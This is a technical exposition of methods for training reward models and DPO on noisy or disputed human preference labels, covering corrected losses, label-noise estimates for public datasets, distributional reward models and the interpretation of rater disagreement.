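Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used an early version of this correction in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip in each pair. The reward model assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, which amounts to a 5% flip rate because half of random answers are right by luck. The researchers reasoned that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however large the gap between two clips, whereas under Bradley–Terry the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero as the gap grows.

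### An unbiased loss

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed term that conservative DPO adds:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. To see why, let $D$ be the margin in favour of the correct winner. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is right and $\Delta = D$. With probability ε it is reversed and $\Delta = -D$. The average of the numerator is therefore

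$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(D) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-D)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-D) - \varepsilon\,\ell(D)\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(D).$$

The terms in $\ell(-D)$ cancel, and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves $\ell(D)$.

The price is variance. Since $\ell(-D) - \ell(D) = D$, a flip changes the loss by $D/(1-2\varepsilon)$, and the variance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,D^2.$$

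This variance is $0.44D^2$ at a flip rate of 20%, $6D^2$ at 40% and about $25D^2$ at 45%. Near 50% the labels carry almost no information, and the division magnifies the noise along with the little signal that remains. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that skipping the division, which doesn't move the minimum, keeps the variance bounded. But it also shrinks the average signal by the same factor as the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is no better.

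The same identity turns the conservative loss into $\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\Delta$, which penalises wide margins, and the unbiased loss into $\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\Delta/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which rewards them. The corrections are opposite, but people confuse them. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) presents the conservative formula as robust DPO, so it is worth checking the sign of the $\Delta$ term before relying on an implementation.

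### The three losses at a flip rate of 20%

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes Δ upwards at four margins. The last column gives the probability of preferring A that each loss would learn from a single pair with many labels, 74% of which favor A. If raters would choose A 90% of the time and a fifth of the labels are flipped, the expected share for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

| Loss | Δ = −4 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1.39 | Δ = 4 | Fitted probability of A |
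|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Conservative | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.64 |
| Noisy-channel | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Unbiased | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Only the last two losses recover the 90%. The conservative loss adds another 20% of flips to labels that already contain them, so it ends up further from the truth than the uncorrected loss. Its minimum is in a different place from that of the noisy-channel loss, even though it is an upper bound on that loss, which is the usual justification for using it.

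The noisy-channel loss has its minimum in the right place, which is what matters for training. Its average value does differ from that of the ordinary loss on correct labels, which is why Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that it is biased too.

The noisy-channel and unbiased losses differ most when the model strongly contradicts a label. At a margin of −4, the chance of a flip under the noisy-channel loss is 93%, so the label has almost no effect. The unbiased loss gives that label a larger gradient than the ordinary loss does and relies on other labels to cancel the error. The noisy-channel loss is risky when the model is confidently wrong, because it discounts the labels that could correct the model.

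### Robust DPO in theory and in its first tests

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues called training with the unbiased loss robust DPO and proved a bound on its error. For a simple class of models, with a known flip rate and starting answers that are varied enough, the error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. To match the accuracy of clean data, a developer needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. For neural networks in general, the bound has an extra term that doesn't vanish as data accumulate.

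In one test, researchers trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When the researchers trained a separate reward model instead, the unbiased loss scored 0.94, the conservative loss 0.87 and the ordinary loss 0.78. The conservative loss may do better than the ordinary one in this case because its soft target keeps the reward model from fitting flipped labels with extreme scores.

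They also used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, HH-RLHF, whose flip rate is unknown. They tried four assumed flip rates with robust DPO, found that 10% worked best, and used it for conservative DPO too. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. The comparison slightly favours robust DPO, because they chose the rate using only its results.

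### A test in October 2026

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and told both corrected losses the true rate. A reward model then compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so 50% means equally good:

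| Flipped labels | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

Conservative DPO again did worse than no correction. Robust DPO helped, but with 30% of labels flipped it recovered about a third of the lost performance. It did much better on film reviews, where its score was near-perfect.

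This test left out the noisy-channel loss, which Luo and colleagues included only in simulations with a simple linear reward. In those simulations, its relative error under random flips was 0.385, compared with 0.406 for robust DPO and 0.632 for the ordinary loss. Nearly all of the improvement was in the size of the rewards, because random flips mostly shrink the rewards without changing which answers look better. The direction of the estimated reward was off by 0.383 radians with both the ordinary loss and robust DPO, and by 0.374 with the noisy-channel loss.

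When the flips depended on a feature of the comparison, they skewed the direction of the estimate, and correcting for an overall flip rate barely helped. The error in direction was 0.591 with the ordinary loss, 0.592 with robust DPO and 0.571 with the noisy-channel loss.

### Choosing ε without knowing it

A developer with a real dataset doesn't know the flip rate ε and may not be able to infer it from the labels alone. If 74% of the labels favor A, a true share of 90% with a flip rate of 20% fits the data as well as a true share of 74% with no flips. But if ε is the same for every comparison and 97% of the labels on an obvious one agree, ε can't be above 3%. A developer can therefore learn more about ε from a few obvious check questions, each put to many raters, than from thousands of close comparisons.

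Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts labels held out of training. This can work even though the held-out labels are noisy too. A model that agrees with a share $a$ of the correct labels agrees with a share $(1-2\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon$ of labels randomly flipped at rate $\varepsilon$, so better models still score higher. The method fails when the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

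Overestimating the flip rate ε is risky with the unbiased loss. If the recorded share is 74% and the developer assumes a flip rate of 30%, the implied true share is (0.74 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with no flipped labels, the relative error was 0.445 for robust DPO, 0.311 for the noisy-channel loss, and 0.162 for the ordinary loss.

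### Estimated noise in public datasets

In May 2026, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published estimates for five common datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Flagged | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
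| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Each rate is the fraction of items flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags a label when a classifier predicts a different one with enough confidence. A flagged label may still be correct, because the classifier may be wrong.

The two highest figures are hard to believe as error rates. Random labels would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 47.77% would make SHP's labels almost pure noise. SHP infers its preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and a classifier that predicts those votes badly will flag many labels even if the dataset records every vote correctly. The count for HH-RLHF is exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training set, which suggests that the researchers treated each answer as a separate item. A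 mediocre answer that beat a worse one would then be labeled good, and a classifier given only that answer could reasonably rate it bad even if the original comparison was correct.

A low estimate doesn't prove that the labels are accurate. If nearly all raters favour longer answers, a classifier will learn to do the same and flag the labels of the few raters who judged correctly. The estimates measure how predictable the labels are, which is related to random error but doesn't reveal shared bias.

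### Flip rates that vary by item

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each comparison its own flip probability, to account for some being harder to judge than others. A label with a flip probability of 0.5 has no effect on training, and one above 0.5 pushes the model toward the rejected response. The noisy-channel loss behaves the same way if ε varies by item, because its slope is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$.

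With that much freedom, a learner could treat any label that contradicts its predictions as flipped. Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, prevents this with a penalty. Each label has a weight, the probability that it is correct, which stays at 1 unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough to outweigh the penalty. The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit to resolve the sign ambiguity that also arises for β. *PLC-DPO* (2026) allows for pairs that carry no information about preference as well as flipped pairs.

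A single label is rarely enough to prove that it was flipped. Under Bradley–Terry, even a rater whose labels are never flipped will sometimes choose the lower-reward answer. Luo and colleagues show that if flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, a learner who knows the true reward gap $d$ will mistake one for the other with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 1.8% for a gap of 4. Finding every flip among 20,000 comparisons would require a gap of about 10 in every comparison.

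In the UltraFeedback test, both methods nevertheless beat DPO trained on the original labels. With 30% of labels flipped, the win rate was 55.1% for RW-DPO and 54.0% for PLC-DPO. They probably did not achieve this by finding the flipped labels. Both also won when no labels had been flipped, with 52.8% and 53.8%. RW-DPO flagged fewer than a third of the flipped labels, and when 10% were flipped, about three quarters of its flags fell on unflipped ones. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. Some of UltraFeedback's original labels may be wrong, so there would be errors to correct even when none had been flipped. Alternatively, the methods may help by reducing the influence of pairs that the model fits badly for any reason.

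### Dropping labels that disagree with their neighbours

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, checks each label against the labels of similar answers. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of rearranging one distribution into another at the lowest cost. One distribution consists of the answers with their recorded labels, and the other consists of the same answers with the model's current predictions. Matching label $i$ to prediction $j$ costs

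$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j),$$

where $z$ is a numerical summary of the text, $r$ is the label and $\hat r$ is the prediction. A match is cheap only if the two texts are similar and the label fits the prediction. Standard optimal transport has to match everything, including wrong labels. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ, leaves out the most expensive matches, and trains the model on the rest.

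Suppose five answers give the same chicken recipe in nearly the same words, and raters label four of them good and one bad. The model learns to predict "good" for all five, so the "bad" label doesn't closely match any prediction, and with κ at 0.8 the method drops it. This is the right result if the label was a misclick, but if the fifth recipe left the chicken raw, the method has dropped the most useful label of the five. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume correct labels are more consistent across similar texts than wrong ones.

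In their main test, they flipped 20% of the labels in the three datasets with low estimated noise. The table shows the mean squared error on unaltered test labels. F-correction is a noisy-channel method that estimates the error rates. ILDE was the strongest competitor.

| Dataset | No correction | F-correction | ILDE | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
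| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

Dropping labels accounted for most of the gain, since the errors were still only 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062 without the text-similarity term. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.745 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when fine-tuned with the SelectiveRM reward model, compared with 0.727 when fine-tuned with the uncorrected one.

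Pan and colleagues designed the method for noise that depends on the item, but the flip rates they report for their tests depend only on whether a label was positive or negative. The method works best with κ near $1-\varepsilon$. They set κ using Cleanlab's estimate of the flip rate, so a poor estimate would make the method drop too many labels or too few.

### Ratings that are wrong by degrees

When a label records only which answer won, the only possible error is a reversal. On a graded scale, a rater can also be off by one step, and choosing "slightly better" instead of "much better" does less harm than choosing the wrong side. Reducing the scale to two values distorts the size of these errors. Pan and colleagues split HelpSteer's helpfulness scores, which run from 0 to 4, into high and low. If the cut falls between 2 and 3, scoring an answer 2 when it deserves a 3 flips its label, while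 scoring it 0 when it deserves a 2 leaves the label unchanged.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual ways of using grades because developers set the numbers by hand, without modelling how raters choose a grade. One recipe assigns target probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four grades, from strongest to weakest. This is the conservative loss with a flip rate that rises from 5% for the strongest grade to 35% for the weakest.

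They use ordinal regression instead, which learns thresholds that divide the range of reward differences into grades. If $s$ is A's reward minus B's and $\zeta_k$ is the upper threshold of grade $k$, the probability of that grade or a lower one is $\sigma(\zeta_k - s)$. With thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, for example, the probabilities are:

| Grade | A better by 2 | B better by 2 | Likelihood ratio for A |
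|---|---|---|---|
| B much better | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| B slightly better | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| About equal | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 |
| A slightly better | 0.46 | 0.04 | 11 |
| A much better | 0.27 | 0.01 | 40 |

If A is better by 2, the fitting grade is "A slightly better". The rater picks a different grade more than half the time but says B is better less than 5% of the time. The learner estimates from the data how strong each grade is as evidence.

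On held-out comparisons, Afsharrad and colleagues' models predicted the rater's grade to within one step about 85% of the time. Their reward models matched or beat those trained with hand-set numbers on most tests. Like Bradley–Terry, ordinal regression assigns almost no probability to a mistake when the gap between two responses' rewards is wide, so one misclick at the wrong end of the scale can distort the rewards. Adding a small fixed chance of a random grade, as Christiano and colleagues did for two-way choices, would limit this distortion.

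## Training on the spread of answers when raters disagree

Ten people compare answers A and B, and seven choose A. Suppose that one answer is correct, that each rater independently has a 70% chance of picking it, and that the learner starts at even odds. By Pearl's rule, the final odds are

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{7-3} \approx 30,$$

which is a probability of about 0.97 that A is correct. If the developer wants to know what share of people prefer A, the best estimate is 0.7.

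Either number can serve as a soft label, a training target given as a probability, but the two change differently as votes accumulate. With 70 votes against 30, the probability that A is correct is practically 1, while the estimated share is still 0.7, with a standard error of 5 percentage points instead of 14. The choice of label can't be made from the counts alone, since both cases produce the same split.

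### Three roles for a rater

The right label depends on why the developer asked people in the first place. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community prefers. Or they can have authority, which means that their decision gives the developer a reason to comply even if the developer disagrees. Each role has different consequences for the process:

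| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | What to do with a 7–3 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers and with each other | Use one answer, which the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Agreement with each other | Use one answer, usually |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community | Neither kind of agreement | Keep the share, 0.7 |
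| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | Apply a fair rule, perhaps majority vote |

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If such designers think B is better, the seven votes for A count as mistakes. Anthropic's work from the same year is closer to evidence, since the company let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

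Coyne thinks a single answer is usually enough for facts, but using one loses some information. Under the assumptions above, a 6–4 split gives A a probability of only 0.84, yet the hard label is the same as for a 7–3 split.

A binding vote decides a matter instead of reporting on it, so it has no error rate or likelihood ratio, and its authority can't be treated as evidence. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no such authority. A group can acquire it if it represents the public and the company agrees to defer to it, which is rarely true of crowdworkers. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, add that the people a system affects usually don't label its data, and may have their own views on who should label it.

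Unclear instructions can mix the roles. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne notes that a rater could read this as a question about company policy, their own opinion or community standards. If raters read it differently, a 7–3 split would combine answers to different questions. Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question: extension for the model's tone, evidence about facts for a medication dose, evidence about preferences for whether a word is offensive, and authority for whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy.

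### Vote shares as training targets

Training a classifier on vote shares takes only a small change to the loss. If $p$ is the predicted probability of A, the loss for the 7–3 item is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. With a majority label, the loss would be lowest at 1. The formula is the conservative loss with a flip rate of 30%, except that the 30% comes from votes on this item instead of an assumption about the whole dataset.

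Instead of computing the share of votes for each answer, a developer can train on hard labels drawn at random from the votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that the expected loss is the same as with soft labels. Drawing single votes only makes the training steps noisier.

Much of the early work used images. CIFAR-10H, from 2019, contains more than 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 pictures in ten categories, including some blurry animals that could be cats or dogs. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, a paper first posted in November 2025, used 1,103 of these images, chosen to include many ambiguous ones. They also used ChaosNLI, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another, and POPQUORN, where they rate how polite a text is. For each task, the researchers trained one classifier on vote shares and one on majority labels.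 Accuracy is agreement with the majority, and the divergence (KL, as before) measures the distance from the raters' distribution:

| Task | Raters per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, vote shares | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, hard subset | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

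Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but their figures average about 20%, and only the image task reached 32%. The classifiers trained on vote shares also matched the raters' uncertainty more closely. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between model and rater uncertainty rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

The lower divergence is expected, because the soft-label loss equals this divergence plus a constant. The accuracy results are more informative. Including the minority's votes in training never clearly reduced agreement with the majority, and raised it by 3.5 points on ChaosNLI. The researchers trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed network, so the comparison isolates the effect of the labels but doesn't show what happens when a whole language model learns from them.

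Label smoothing also softens the labels, but it needs no extra raters because it mixes every hard label with the same amount of uniform noise. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that smoothing beat real vote shares only on the most ambiguous third of items, and only when it was so heavy that it spoiled the predictions on clear ones.

Singh and colleagues go further and argue that when raters legitimately disagree, the distribution of answers is the ground truth and not a noisy estimate of it. This is plausible for politeness, although seven votes are still a noisy estimate of what a population thinks. It is much less plausible for the images. The animal in the blurry photograph was a cat or a dog, and a 7–3 split describes how the photograph looks to people. That split is the right target for a model of human perception, but not for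 a model that identifies animals. The argument depends mostly on the disagreement being legitimate, which the experiments don't test.

### Why raters disagree

Data can help show whether disagreement over AI answers is legitimate. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets that Huang and colleagues later used for RGPO. Not counting cases where no rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

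Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often several for one pair. The most common were:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
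| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Raters have real disagreements about answer length because they want different amounts of detail. Length is also a standard example of shared bias, since raters as a group lean towards longer answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences, not raters' mistakes. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a sensible reason for almost any vote. Also, none of their ten categories covers a rater who misread or clicked carelessly (the "Errors" category refers to flaws in the AI's answers). *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) repeats the figure that under 25% of disagreements are pure rater error, but the taxonomy can't support this because it has no category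 for such errors.

Looking at the same rater across many items gives better evidence of whether disagreement comes from taste or carelessness, because taste affects answers more consistently. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that disagreement mostly followed stable tendencies of individual raters instead of scattering at random around a common answer. Such a tendency can still be a mistake that the rater makes consistently.

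### A single reward as a Borda count

Most reward models assign one score to each answer without information about which rater made each judgment. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when raters want different things, such a model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

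Suppose seven of ten raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other three rank them B, C, A. A beats B 70% of the time and C 70% of the time, so its win rates add up to 1.4. B beats A 30% of the time and C every time, so its win rates add up to 1.3. A therefore comes first, which matches the majority's ranking.

Now add a poor answer, D. The seven put it last, and the three put it just above A:

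| | against A | against B | against C | against D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| B | 0.3 | – | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | – | 1 | 1.3 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.3 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their preference between A and B, and nobody likes D best. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these numbers gives B a reward about 0.27 higher than A's. The model predicts that 57% of raters would choose B over A, but 70% chose A.

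The reason lies in how the fit works. At the best-fitting rewards $\hat r$, every answer's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(\hat r_a - \hat r_c) = \sum_{c\neq a} P(a \text{ beats } c).$$

The left side rises with $\hat r_a$, so an answer with more wins in total gets a higher reward, whichever opponents it beat.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the seven falsely rank B last, B's total drops to 0.9, C's rises to 2.0, and A wins again with 2.1.

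The count also doesn't measure how much people care. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point when the information is included and the other 20% gain 20 points. Including it gains 3.2 points per user on average, but loses the vote by 80 to 20. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that weighting votes by intensity favours whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

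The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can fit any rewards, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers. Many preference datasets have only two answers per question, and the Borda count for a single pair is the majority vote, so the reversal in the example can't happen within one question. It can still happen across questions, when the model applies what it learned about one kind of answer to another.

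### Rewards with a mean and a spread

A Bradley–Terry reward model can express a 7–3 split only by setting the two rewards $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, apart. It does this whether all ten raters found the answers nearly equal or seven loved A and three hated it. Distributional reward models give every answer a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, so that

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

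where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, the probability is 76% when both spreads are 1 and over 99.9% when both are 0.2.

The spread lets a developer avoid answers that some raters would strongly reject. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the unsafe reply higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety training. A distributional model that ranked replies by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores did so for 13%, though its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was two points lower. The improvement came from using the lowest scores, since the same model favored the unsafe reply 32% of the time when it ranked replies by their average score.

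Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can predict which pairs people will disagree about. They measured this with AUROC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. On MultiPref, a standard model scored 0.46 when trained on majority labels and 0.44 when trained on every individual vote. A mean-and-spread model scored 0.62, which is better than chance but far from reliable for any single pair. It picked the preferred answer as often as the standard model did.

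Spreads are difficult to learn from comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, May 2026) shows that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same constant leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. For example, a gap of 10 with spreads of 10 also gives 76%. By itself this is only a choice of units, like the scale of β. A worse problem arises in practice when a dataset compares each answer with just one other, because each pair then provides only one vote share from which to infer two means and two spreads.

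Their solution adds two quality thresholds, or anchors, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, which one can think of as "acceptable" and "good". Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that an answer clears each one, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

If the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1, an answer that 84% of people call acceptable and 50% call good has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If 98% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1 but the spread is only about 0.5.

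Fang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets. The table shows the smallest model's accuracy on RewardBench, with anchors either from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model acting as judge:

| Training data | One reward, majority labels | One reward, vote shares | Mean and spread | With Skywork anchors | With DeepSeek anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
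| MultiPref | 58.6% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 73.5% | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 64.8% | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 68.6% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Training on vote shares beat training on majority labels on only two of the four datasets, and adding a spread without anchors didn't reliably help. The Skywork anchors gave the best accuracy on HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref, and tied for the best on PersonalLLM, where the raters are ten reward models. With the largest model, adding the anchors to the mean-and-spread version still raised accuracy by almost five points on MultiPref but didn't raise it on HelpSteer2.

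These gains probably did not come from better estimates of disagreement. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any model in the table, and the baselines received no labels from it, so some of the improvement probably comes from a weak model learning from a stronger one. In the proof, the anchor labels reflect how opinions about an answer vary, but here one AI judge gave each answer one score, which contains no information about how much people disagree. A fairer test would give a single-reward model the same labels, or collect the anchors from several people.

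A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't represent the ratings of an answer that most people love and the rest hate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) instead predicts a probability for each score from 1 to 9. If an answer has a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 2, it beats an answer certain to score 5 in 70% of comparisons, and the distribution still shows both groups of raters. An optional second stage uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the scores to absolute quality, much as anchors do.

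This model was 1 to 2 points more accurate than the same network with a Bradley–Terry loss. With the quality labels, its calibration error on RewardBench fell from 10.6% to 5.2%, so its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Neither result shows that it captures disagreement. The researchers trained it on ordinary chosen and rejected pairs without vote shares, and they show that the loss pushes chosen answers towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they didn't compare the predicted distributions with the spread of real raters' scores.

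### Few votes, careless votes and a single output

Soft labels need several votes per item, but according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, major public preference datasets have one rater per item or record only a consensus. Even four votes, as in MultiPref, are too few to tell whether a particular pair is controversial. If 70% of people prefer A, four raters will be unanimous for A 24% of the time, and will tie or favour B 35% of the time. These errors matter less for training, because they average out over many similar items. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* finds that the match to the full distribution stops improving after relatively few raters.

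Vote shares also count careless raters' votes as real opinions. Suppose four of the ten raters read the answers and all prefer A, while the other six click at random. The expected result is again seven to three, although nobody who read the answers disagreed. Some raters may also have no stable preference. A developer could use the Dawid–Skene model to estimate from the votes which raters are reliable, but it would also discard the votes of raters who consistently disagree with the majority.

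*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to try to remove noise while keeping minority views. It treats a view shared by many people in one group as real disagreement, and isolated unusual answers as errors. On synthetic data with known answers, the model recovered those answers better than traditional methods did. However, it needs the relevant groups to be specified in advance, and someone whose tastes don't match their demographic group will still look like a poor rater.

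*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) finds that removing suspected spammers distorts the distribution of labels, and that each definition of a spammer excludes different people. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a rater who named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 texts. This rater may just label sparingly, though the labels look like constant disagreement with everyone else. A developer can notice this only if the dataset records who gave each label.

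The last objection is that a system still has to give an answer. Suppose a reward model has learned the 7–3 split perfectly, with A's reward $\ln(7/3)$ above B's. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the best policy under RLHF gives A with odds of $(7/3)^{1/\tau}$ to 1, where τ is the strength of the drift penalty. At τ = 1 the odds stay at 7 to 3. At τ = 0.1 they are almost 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never gives B, the answer the minority preferred.

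Reproducing the raters' split in the output isn't obviously better than always giving the majority answer. If 70% of users prefer A and a system gives A at random 70% of the time, a user gets the answer they prefer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Always giving A satisfies 70% of users. The minority gains from the soft label only if the system can tell who is asking, or does something different when people disagree. Jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne cites as an example of authority, has the developer specify which groups decide and in what proportion. Its creators defend this by arguing that no classifier can please everyone, so "we have to make a choice".

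A system can sometimes avoid the choice by asking what the user wants, but common evaluations discourage this. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score two kinds of reply to ambiguous requests. The judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to replies that asked for clarification.

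## An experiment in which raters missed swapped answers

A vote share describes people's preferences only if the voters had any, and sometimes they don't. In an old experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choices by differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) cites this result and tests whether people who rate AI answers notice when someone swaps their choice.

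Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each saw 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF and picked the better answer in each pair. After half of the choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a written reason. Six of these ten pages showed the answer the person had picked. The other four showed the answer the person had rejected, without an A or B label and without the chosen answer for comparison.

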